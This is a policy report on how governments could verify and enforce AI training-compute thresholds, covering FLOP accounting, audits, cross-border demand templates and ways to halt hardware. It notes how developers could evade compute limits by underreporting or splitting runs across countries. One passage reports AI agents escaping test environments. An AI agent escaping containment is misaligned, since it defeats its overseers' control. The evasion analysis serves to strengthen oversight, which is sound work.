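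Simpler signed records exist. For example, an open-source tool certifies how a chip produced a result. A related feature, Confidential Computing, keeps data secret even from the owner of the machine. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing confidential information. But Ansari reported in April 2026 that Nvidia's version did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, which rules out using it to certify a large training run.

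The security record of such features is also poor. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in chips they have already sold. Replacing the roughly four million data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023 would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

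### Asking the staff

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, and large AI projects involve hundreds of employees who could report violations. Baker and colleagues propose that a developer send its staff on regular visits, all of the same length, to an office that the auditor controls, so that the employer could not tell who had reported something. The auditor could also ask employees who suspect no violation for facts to check against the developer's declarations, such as how long a training run took or how many chips it used.

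Nobody knows how often staff evidence would expose a determined government or company, which could limit knowledge of a violation to a few loyal people. Such evidence is still valuable for compute accounting because its errors have different causes from errors in power readings and checkpoints. A developer who has falsified those records also needs engineers who will repeat the false story in private.

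### What counts towards the threshold?

Even a perfect record of a chip's activity does not settle whether a model is above a threshold, because the law has to define which operations count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the EU does this. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, providers may estimate training compute by tracking GPU use or from the model's architecture. The GPU method is the formula used in the worked example above. For the other method, Erben and colleagues recommend a simple approximation:

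training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text a model learns from. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it. Multiplying these six operations by Llama 3.1 405B's 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Meta's 16,384 H100s would need about 67 days at 40% utilisation to reach the smaller total, so an auditor could check whether the cluster was busy for roughly that long.

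Erben and colleagues want providers to report both estimates, which usually agree but can differ by a factor of two. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This leaves a lot of room for underreporting. A provider that used 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9.5 × 10^24, which is within a factor of two and below the EU threshold. An auditor could also check the electricity used for training, or investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

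Recomputation makes a smaller difference, but it can decide a borderline case. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Baker and colleagues distinguish between model FLOP, which exclude the repeated operations, and hardware FLOP, which include them. If the chips repeat the entire prediction step, they perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. A training run of 8 × 10^24 model FLOP then takes 1.07 × 10^25 hardware FLOP, and whether it exceeds the threshold depends on which measure the law uses.

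The EU counts a provider's own fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model, towards the compute total, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use more compute than the EU's threshold to modify the model and still not normally take on a provider's duties.

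Experts and lawmakers disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data made by other models. Erben and colleagues would exclude it because developers can reuse the data for many models and an auditor can rarely tell which model generated it. They acknowledge that the AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. PPC Land reports that the Commission's guidelines also include it. Counting this compute follows the Act more closely, but a developer who downloads a dataset may not know how much compute went into it.

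Erben and colleagues would also exclude compute used in experiments that a developer abandons. They would by default count only the largest model's compute when a developer combines several models into one that switches between them. A model that combines ten others, each trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would then count as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, although the total was 9 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues recognise that developers might exploit this rule and say regulators should reconsider it if that happens.

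Exclusions like these make compute accounting harder. Hardware records show that chips were busy, but not which training technique they were running. An operator could describe a forbidden run as a series of abandoned experiments, and an auditor would have to examine the work itself to disprove that. For a similar reason, Erben and colleagues advise lawmakers not to exclude particular techniques, though their own definition has several exclusions. A broader count would include some compute that adds little to a model's abilities, but it would be far easier to audit.

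### Self-reported figures and the Illinois audits

Current rules use few of these methods. Ansari found that the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the UK's voluntary arrangements all relied on compute figures that companies reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to check whether the figures were accurate or whether companies had disclosed every relevant run. The European Commission can demand documents and compare them, but Erben and colleagues concede that this cannot reliably expose fraud unless the regulator or a trusted third party has access to the hardware.

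Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It is the first American law to require large developers to have annual independent audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no such requirement (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The Illinois bill also sets rules for auditors' access, keeping records and publishing results (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)).

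Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The shift concerns how companies manage risk, not how much compute a model used, and they will have to demonstrate that their safety processes work as intended. The compute figure matters earlier, because it helps determine whether the law applies to a developer. A company that wrongly put its largest model at 9 × 10^25 operations would therefore have no reason to hire an auditor.

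Illinois could ask auditors to check the compute figures of every large model a covered developer trains, including those reported just below the threshold. Companies that claim to have no model above the threshold would need a separate check, perhaps based on cloud operators' records. In 2028, auditors would have to rely mainly on such records, site inspections and interviews, because chips that securely count their own operations are unlikely to be widespread by then.

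## How can one standard demand work in many countries?

Illinois can make a developer hire an auditor, but it can't send that auditor into a data centre in Malaysia. The Malaysian authorities could send one if they knew which building to visit and what to look for. If every government words its questions differently, nobody can add up the answers to catch a training run split between two countries.

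A demand template is a standard request that many governments could send or answer. The request may be for information, an inspection or a halt to a computation. It states units, evidence and deadlines but doesn't rely on any one country's law.

A government can fill in such a form without knowing whether the answers are true. Each country would therefore attach the result of its own capacity check, so readers could tell figures confirmed by inspectors from untested figures supplied by companies.

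No existing AI regime combines a common demand with a check of what each country can verify, but several forms contain parts of this template. Malaysia is now trying to build some of the capacity to verify.

### What the template has to fix

| Item | What governments have to agree on | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Units and number precision | Which operations count, and in which number format | The same run is above the threshold in one country and below it in another |
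| Counting period | Start and end dates, and how to carry over unfinished runs | A run that spans two periods looks like two small ones |
| Sites | The smallest site to list | Small clusters go unreported |
| Operator and owner | Who runs the hardware, who owns it, and their parent companies | The authority questions a company that has no records |
| Runs over several sites | When to add sites or customers together | A developer splits its run |
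| Evidence | Which records support each figure, and who has checked them | Confirmed figures look the same as guesses |
| Deadline | Time allowed for an answer and for a halt | The run ends first |
| No answer | What the sender may assume and do | Silence is the safest reply |

A small difference in how countries count operations can change whether a developer exceeds a compute threshold. Suppose a developer does 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training in each of two countries. One country counts only the operations that the model needs. The other also counts calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, and arrives at 6 × 10^24. The two reports add up to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. If both countries had used the narrower count, the total would have been 9 × 10^24, which is below it.

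American officials have already written some usable definitions. A reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The text, in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), also specified that a cluster's peak rate must exclude sparsity, a technique that raises a chip's nominal speed by skipping zeros. (AGORA is a public collection of AI laws and policies.)

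US export rules measure chips in total processing performance (TPP), which avoids the problem of number formats. TPP is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so both formats give about 16,000 TPP. This works for a capacity threshold, but to compare training totals, an auditor would still have to know which format the developer used.

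BIS, the US export-control agency, uses the same unit in a rule on remote access to AI chips published on 19 November 2026. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers need a licence to deliver advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. That is close to the size of the smallest cluster that could exceed the EU's training threshold within a year, although the US and EU set their numbers for different purposes.

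The rule also covers runs over several sites, because BIS counts digitally linked data centres together, such as those that share resources or balance work between them. A template would have to total compute by customer as well as by site to catch a developer that moves an unfinished model between unconnected sites. Katten already advises operators to track the total for each group of related customers.

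Two American texts show how to handle a failure to answer. Under the new rule, if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the chip supplier must presume a forbidden use unless it can resolve the doubt. Under the 2024 proposal, a company that had reported a large run or cluster would have had to report again in each of the next seven quarters, confirming "no applicable activities" if it had nothing new to report. A missing confirmation would have been a reason to investigate.

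### What each country has to settle for itself

The legal basis for a demand can't be standard, because governments have different powers. Even the United States may have exceeded its own. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also pressed for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed one. If a template copied the American clauses, every country that adopted it would face the same doubt about its legal authority.

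Secrecy rules also differ between countries. In 2024, CDT, an American digital-rights group, objected to a separate Commerce Department proposal on cloud customers. Its *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* argues that cloud companies would have had to hand over customer data that the US Stored Communications Act forbids them to disclose without a subpoena or other legal process. Collecting and keeping so much data might also have broken the EU's data protection law. A template can avoid part of this conflict by standardising the reported result while the records stay in each country. A national inspector could read the customer files and pass on only a code for each customer, its total FLOP and a note on how the inspector checked it. The governments would have to agree on the codes to match one customer's totals across countries.

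Each country must also choose which body will carry out inspections. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models while national authorities oversee other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Malaysia's trade ministry is collecting data on data-centre customers, but its Digital Ministry is drafting the law on data centres. A template should therefore describe the task and let each government name the office.

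How a government can stop hardware also depends on local arrangements. One government may be able to order a utility to cut the power, while another can only tell an operator to close an account. The template can specify that a named computation must have stopped and what evidence would show it.

### Checking the customers of cloud operators

Much of the information for a template would come from cloud operators, and banks offer a model for collecting it. Banks must verify who their clients are under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of AI compute. These companies can suspend a customer at any time, whereas a government can't take back a chip once it has been exported.

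Egan and Heim wanted the US government to set a threshold, revise it regularly and require operators to report high-risk customers. They thought the scheme would need international alignment to be effective in the long term, because strict checks in one country could cost its cloud companies business.

The Commerce Department proposed its own version in January 2024. According to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), the rule would have required American cloud companies to verify each foreign customer's name, address and means of payment, to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. After learning of a deal that could lead to a foreign customer training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks, a company would have had 15 days to report it. The department left the technical definition of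 such a model to later rules.

The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip, but not the data centre's location. The address and the "location(s) from which the training request originates" both concern the customer, who could be on a different continent from the chips. A foreign government receiving a copy would not have known whether the run was on its own territory.

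The deadlines were also long. A foreign reseller's report could have reached the department 30 days after the deal, and 10,000 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in 29 days.

Such duties are hardest to apply when customers have customers of their own. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the new remote-access rule may require operators to identify their customers' customers, and that their existing contracts may not entitle them to this information.

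### Do existing forms ask for compute, and does anyone check the answers?

The September 2024 reporting proposal came closest to a compute return. Every quarter, American companies would have told BIS about any training run or cluster planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds in President Biden's executive order. BIS would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer, 14 for corrections and seven for clarifications. The questions would have had to cover the company's training, security and safety tests. BIS could have added other topics, but the required ones did not include the location of the hardware, and the proposal did not provide for inspections. Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) notes that BIS also asked the public how it should collect and store the sensitive data.

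Neither 2024 proposal appears to have become law. AGORA still listed the reporting rule as a proposal in November 2024 and the cloud-customer rule in March 2025. Both proposals relied partly on President Biden's order, which is no longer in force.

Providers use the EU's model documentation form to record how much compute and energy they used for training, how they measured the compute and how long the training took. The AI Office can request this record. The form is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, but the AI Act requires providers to keep much of the same information. The form describes a model, so it doesn't list the data centres where the training took place.

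The AI Office also sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and training data. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission did not disclose who received them or which countries the companies were based in, but it confirmed that there were more than thirty.

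These requests have the procedural parts that a template needs. Each must state its legal basis and purpose, the information it requires, a deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. This is a large change from May 2026, when European regulators could test the most advanced models only if the companies volunteered access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission is also building secure test environments so it does not have to rely on providers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But testing a model shows what it can do and does not show how much compute went into it, and none of the questions reported so far concerns compute.

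The requests have also exposed the limits of self-reporting, one of which is that a standard form can't collect facts the company doesn't have. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

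The Hiroshima framework is the most international of these forms. It came out of the G7 group of rich democracies, and the OECD has run it since February 2025. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round produced 25 reports. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD publishes and analyses the reports but does not describe any procedure for verifying them. The questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* cover an organisation's practices, such as risk management, cybersecurity and the labelling of AI-generated content, but not how much compute it has or where.

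| Form | Training compute? | Location of the hardware? | Who can check the answers? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting proposal, 2024 | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Not on the list of topics | BIS, through further questions | Apparently never final |
| US cloud-customer proposal, 2024 | Yes, an estimate | No | Commerce Department, mainly for identity checks | Apparently never final |
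| EU model documentation form | Yes | No | AI Office, through documents and model tests | In use |
| EU information requests, 2026 | Not in the reported questions | No, though the Commission asked which incidents happened in Europe | AI Office, through documents and model tests | Under way |
| Hiroshima framework | No | No | No procedure described | In use, voluntary |
| US remote-access rule, 2026 | No, it measures capacity | Yes, by data centre and linked sites | Chip suppliers, then BIS when they apply for a licence | In force |

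To compare a declared training run with the chips that performed it, an authority needs to know how much compute the run used and the site where it ran. Neither the forms that cover training compute nor the rule that covers sites provides both.

### A demand that the host state cannot check

Malaysia faces a detailed demand without the means to verify the answers. The remote-access rule gives data centres that already provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies until about mid-February 2027 to obtain an American licence. It also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. According to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data centres to comply and said his ministry would inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had clarified the rules.

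On 1 December he told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked the United States for a list of the buyers. The United States will soon have much of this information, because the rule requires exporters to report monthly on chips they ship without a licence to American-owned recipients in Malaysia, and chips for other buyers will need a licence. Unless the two governments share it, Malaysia will know less than the United States about the buildings that house the chips, even though Malaysia could inspect them and the United States would need its permission to enter.

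Malaysia plans to require data centres to declare their GPU imports, electricity use, locations, operators and largest customers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that officials would also need to count the chips, because power use alone is too imprecise. The minister has not said whether operators must give serial numbers or whether officials will inspect the sites. He has offered to tell US authorities on request which facilities hold particular GPUs.

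The plan would also be too narrow to enforce a compute threshold. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), operators will have to declare only GPUs that fall under US export controls. That would probably leave out chips made in China, which can also be used to train a model illegally. Most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and colocation operators may not know who the users are. The government expects to introduce its data-centre bill in 2027, after the US deadline.

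### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has combined common rules with local checks since the early 1970s. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons sign safeguards agreements based on one standard text. For each nuclear plant, the state and the agency then negotiate a facility attachment, which sets out where operators measure the material, which records they keep and how often inspectors come. The state must run its own accounting system, and the inspectors verify its figures independently.

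The agency also uses the same quantities for every country. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and sets its deadlines for detecting a diversion by how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. Countries with little or no nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends most inspection procedures. An AI agreement could borrow all of this, with one standard text, an attachment for each large data centre and a short form for countries that have none.

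The main lesson from failure is that inspectors can miss undeclared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, partly at a location they had been visiting. The IAEA responded with an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails in several ways. Nuclear material stays where it is and inspectors can weigh it, but a finished training run may leave only records and a file. People can also use AI chips in another country over a network, which is impossible with uranium. Finally, nuclear safeguards apply in full only to states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute, and both are among the five states that the treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons. An AI agreement with the same exemption would miss about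 four-fifths of the world's AI compute.

### Aviation audits and certified jurisdictions

Aviation offers a model for checking national regulators. Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited governments' oversight of air safety. Its auditors check every state for the same things: the necessary laws, enough trained inspectors, a licensing system and a way to correct dangerous faults. They leave the inspection of airlines to each government.

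Other countries penalize poor oversight. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own check of whether countries meet ICAO's standards, and if a country fails, its airlines can't open new routes to the United States. The FAA downgraded Thailand in 2015, after ICAO had found a significant safety concern there, and restored Thailand's rating only in 2025.

Aviation oversight is closer to a capacity check than nuclear accounting is, because it tests what a state's authorities can do. But a country can refuse to let an aircraft land, and it is harder to keep out a trained model that can be sent as a file. Governments also share an interest in preventing crashes, whereas a state with weak compute rules may attract investment while other countries bear the risk.

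*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, uses aviation as one model for a proposed International AI Organization. The organization would certify states, not companies or AI projects, for meeting common standards of oversight. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting AI chips to them. Governments that lack inspection capacity, as Malaysia does, would then have a commercial reason to build it.

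The import ban would be difficult to apply because a customs officer can't see whether a designer used a forbidden model to develop a car part. A state with its own chips and a large home market could ignore both penalties. A certificate also gives a whole jurisdiction one overall rating, although a state may be able to count its chips reliably without knowing what they compute. Separate grades for each kind of demand would be more useful.

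The United States already does something similar on its own. When BIS reviews licences for Malaysia and the other four countries, it will consider each country's export controls and cooperation with American officials. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists measures the United States may take against countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower export-control status. That gives governments a strong incentive to cooperate, but the standard serves American policy towards China, and the United States alone decides who meets it.

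### One demand in three countries

Consider three invented countries that have agreed on a template. Ardia has 200,000 H100-equivalents, all under domestic operators. Belmora has 20,000, in one data centre run by a company from Ardia. Corvia has none, but one of its companies develops AI models on rented chips. All three receive the same demand for the 90 days from 1 January to 31 March:

1. List every site whose computers can draw at least 500 kilowatts, with its chips, operator and owner.
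2. Report the training compute of every customer that used more than 10^24 FLOP, leaving out repeated calculations.
3. Stop any unauthorised run before it reaches 10^25 FLOP.
4. Answer the first two points within 30 days, and mark each figure as inspected, supported by records, or declared only.

**Ardia** can question its operators and send inspectors to every listed site, but it needs chip makers' sales records to look for unlisted ones. At 40% utilisation, its chips perform about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP in the period, so a 5% error in its compute accounting would leave about 3 × 10^25 FLOP uncertain, enough for three runs at the 10^25 threshold. Ardia can therefore confirm the runs its operators declared, but it can't guarantee that there were no others. It could give that guarantee for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

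**Belmora** can count the chips and read the electricity meter, which should show about 33 megawatts at full load with ordinary cooling. The same 5% error would leave only 3 × 10^24 FLOP uncertain, so with good records Belmora could rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. But the operator keeps those records in Ardia. If the operator refuses to share them, Belmora must ask Ardia's government to compel it to. Without the records, Belmora can say only that the site could have performed up to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for six runs of that size.

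**Corvia** has to prove that it hosts no large cluster. Its customs and electricity records, together with chip makers' sales lists, can show that one is very unlikely. It could also ask a country with good satellites to look for sites above about 10 megawatts. It can order its developer to report the training it did abroad, but only Ardia and Belmora can check the figures.

| Demand | Ardia | Belmora | Corvia |
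|---|---|---|---|
| Sites and chips | Can verify with its own inspectors | Can verify with its own inspectors | Can make a large site very unlikely, with foreign help |
| Compute per customer | Can verify declared runs but not rule out others near 10^25 FLOP | Needs the operator or Ardia | Needs Ardia and Belmora |
| Halting one run | Can order its operators to do it | Needs the operator, or must shut down the whole site | Can order its developer to stop but has no hardware to switch off |

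Suppose Corvia's developer used 6 × 10^24 FLOP in each of the other two countries. Neither host would see a breach, but the total is 1.2 × 10^25. Because both hosts report customers above 10^24 in the same unit, Corvia can add the figures to find the total. If Belmora's operator refuses to answer, Corvia will have only one figure. The refusal doesn't prove a violation, but Corvia would know which operator to pursue. To avoid being reported anywhere, the developer would have to spread a run of 10^25 FLOP over more than ten countries.

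A single deadline for a halt would not suit all three countries. If Ardia's operators devoted every chip to one run at 40% utilisation, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 35 hours. In Belmora it would take 14 and a half days. The template could instead set the deadline by a formula, dividing the threshold by the computing speed of the hardware available. The IAEA similarly ties its deadlines to the time needed to make a weapon. Under the formula, Belmora's officials would have time to write to Ardia and wait for a reply, but Ardia's officials would need an operator who could stop a run the same day.

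## Who can stop the hardware, depending on where it stands?

A government that has found an illegal training run still needs someone to stop it before it passes the threshold. The government might turn to the authorities where the chips are located, the company that operates the chips, the company that made them, or the developer. These parties differ greatly in what they can do and how quickly they can do it.

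| Means of cut-off | Who orders it | Who carries it out | Speed | Does it reach installed chips? | Who else it harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power or seizing equipment | Host state | Utility, police or site staff | Hours to days | Yes | Every other customer in the building |
| Closing a cloud account | Home state, host state or the operator itself | Operator | Minutes to days | Yes | The customer's lawful users |
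| Ending updates, repairs or spare parts | Supplier's home state | Supplier | Months to years | Only as equipment fails | Everyone who uses the site |
| Refusing an export licence | Exporting state | Exporter and customs | At once, for the next shipment | No | Lawful buyers and the exporter |
| Letting a chip's licence lapse | Whoever issues the licences | The chip | Whatever time is left on the licence | Only chips with this feature | Everyone who shares the chips |
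| Ordering the developer to stop | Developer's home state | Developer | Hours | Yes, if the developer obeys | The model's users |
| Barring the developer from a market | State where the customers are | Developer and resellers | Weeks to months | No | Customers in that market |

The speeds are rough and leave out any delay from a court challenge.

### Cutting the power

The host state has the most direct means of stopping the hardware, because it can send people to the building. Koopmanschap and Barten would keep a complete shutdown as the last resort in a treaty on AI hardware. If every chip sits in a monitored facility, the operator can cut power to all of a site's chips from a single point, even when inspectors cannot tell what the chips have been computing. Inspectors would then keep checking that the hardware stays off. The paper considers only whether this is technically possible, not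 the legal, commercial and political obstacles.

Disconnecting a site from the grid may not shut it down, since data centres have batteries and usually diesel generators. Disconnecting it from the internet does even less to stop training, because the chips exchange data over the building's internal network and a run can continue with the data already on site. Cutting the internet connection does stop a finished model from serving remote users, and it keeps a developer abroad from copying the model out.

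A power cut also only pauses a run, because developers regularly save checkpoints and lose only the work since the last one. Suppose officials cut the power to 10,000 H100s on day 20 of a run that would have reached 10^25 FLOP on day 29. The developer has already done about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and with a copy of the last checkpoint it can do the remaining 3 × 10^24 on another cluster. Officials therefore have to secure the storage as well as the chips.

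Chinese authorities have already used power cuts against another kind of computing, cryptocurrency mining. In June 2021, Sichuan province gave electricity companies two days to stop supplying 26 suspected mines. The University of Cambridge estimates that China's share of Bitcoin mining fell from 44% in May to zero in July, then rose to 22% by September. The estimates rely on miners' internet addresses, so part of the fall may have been miners hiding their location. Either way, China could close large, known sites within days but did not keep the whole industry shut down.

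If a government cuts the power to a cloud data centre, it also shuts down any systems that hospitals, banks and public offices run there. A threat to cut the power is therefore less credible for a small violation than for a large one.

### Cloud operators as enforcers

An operator can cut off one customer without affecting the rest. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes turning this ability into a legal duty. Operators would have to protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. Airlines similarly must check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases.

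Before training starts, an operator could refuse to supply compute above a set amount until the customer proved that it had notified the government or obtained approval. If a violation came to light later, the operator could slow the job down, take away some of its chips, stop it or close the customer's account.

Heim and colleagues rate closing accounts as "highly feasible", because operators control the hardware physically and through software and already close accounts routinely. Operators can't yet block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, because they can identify a job by its size and the number of chips it uses but can't tell which model it is running. A developer that trains one model and serves another from the same account might therefore lose both if the operator closes that account.

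The main gap is legal. Heim and colleagues conclude that the US government would need new powers to make operators halt training runs. An existing emergency law lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners, but only during a declared national emergency, and it is of little use against American customers. They call for formal rules on who may use compute at a given scale, agreed channels between regulators and operators, and a right of appeal. They would also keep enforcement separate from verification, because a government may have intelligence that the operator lacks, and some violations that an operator finds warrant a milder response than cutting off access.

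An operator that profits from a developer's progress also has a reason to help it hide a violation. Google builds data centres for its own models, and when the paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon. The paper suggests outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes and perhaps operator licences that the government could withdraw.

### Suspensions of customers abroad

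The real cases mostly come from economic sanctions and concern email and office software, not AI training. They are still evidence of how operators behave when a government's rules apply to a customer in another country.

On 18 July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft holds 49.13%. Within days, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams and other services. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) finds no public evidence that the EU ordered this. EU sanctions forbid anyone under EU jurisdiction to provide a sanctioned company with "economic resources", and the Commission's guidance counts services among these. Microsoft is American, but it has European subsidiaries and staff. Christakis thinks it probably stopped the services to avoid a violation, then looked for a lawful way to resume them.

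Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. India's government said it does not recognise unilateral sanctions. The Delhi High Court issued a notice on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025). The court may not have been the only reason, since Microsoft was also talking to the EU. Nayara reduced its refinery output, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

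A cut-off of this kind would have done little to a training run, because the developer would have resumed from its last checkpoint. To stop the run for good, the operator would have had to resist pressure from the customer's own government.

Operators also don't always follow their home state. In November 2018 SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, suspended some Iranian banks while the United States was threatening to sanction companies that dealt with Iran. The EU could only express regret. In 2022 Amsterdam Trade Bank lost access to bank accounts and digital services after the United States and the United Kingdom sanctioned its Russian parent. The bank went bankrupt while still solvent, although the EU had not directly sanctioned it. In both cases the threat of losing American business mattered more than where the operator was based.

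In a less certain case, the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had blocked the email of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied suspending services to the court. Christakis stresses that such suspensions have been rare and narrow.

Fear of shutdown orders has nevertheless changed what operators sell in Europe. Amazon designed its European Sovereign Cloud to keep working if it is cut off from the rest of the world, with staff who live in the EU. Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the German software company SAP agreed with Microsoft to keep Microsoft's cloud services running for government clients of SAP's Delos Cloud, even if a foreign government tries to cut them off. Nobody has yet tested such an arrangement against a real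 order. If it works, Washington can no longer count on Microsoft to close every account in Europe. The SAP agreement covers only public bodies, so it would not protect a private AI developer.

### Suppliers and export licences

An exporter needs an export licence to ship a chip out of the country, but once delivered, an H100 can run without contacting Nvidia or the US government. Refusing the next licence therefore has no effect on chips already delivered.

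Refusing a country new chips does make it fall behind. The world's stock of AI compute recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a country with 10% of the stock that received no new chips would have about 4% after one year and 1.5% after two. But its old chips could still reach a compute threshold, because the threshold is a fixed number.

The United States has started to attach conditions to chips that are already installed. Its remote-access rule of November 2026 requires some data centres to obtain a licence to keep serving Chinese companies. The rule only works on operators that have something to lose, such as their next delivery of chips.

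A supplier can also stop providing updates, repairs and spare parts, but this affects installed hardware very slowly. If about nine of every 2,000 GPUs need replacing each year, as in the study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a cluster of 10,000 would lose about 45 a year. Even if failures were ten times as common, the owner would still have more than 95% of its chips after a year, and a 29-day run would take a day or two longer. Failed network equipment or cooling could do more damage, though other companies can often supply those parts. Without security updates, the site would be easier to hack but could keep running.

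A company can cut off customers who subscribe to its software because their access depends on a continuing service. In October 2019 the American company Adobe announced that it would shut off its design and document programs throughout Venezuela to comply with a presidential order. Christakis reports that Adobe obtained a US licence and restored service within weeks. Chip makers could gain the same power to cut off customers if their chips needed regular permission to keep working.

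### Chips that need a licence to run

Researchers call one such design offline licensing. It would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a key into each chip that lets it recognise genuine licences, along with a counter that the owner can't reset.
2. A regulator, or the manufacturer acting for it, issues a digitally signed licence for that chip. The licence permits a set number of operations or a set period of use.
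3. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works.
4. If the licence runs out before a new one arrives, the chip slows down or stops.

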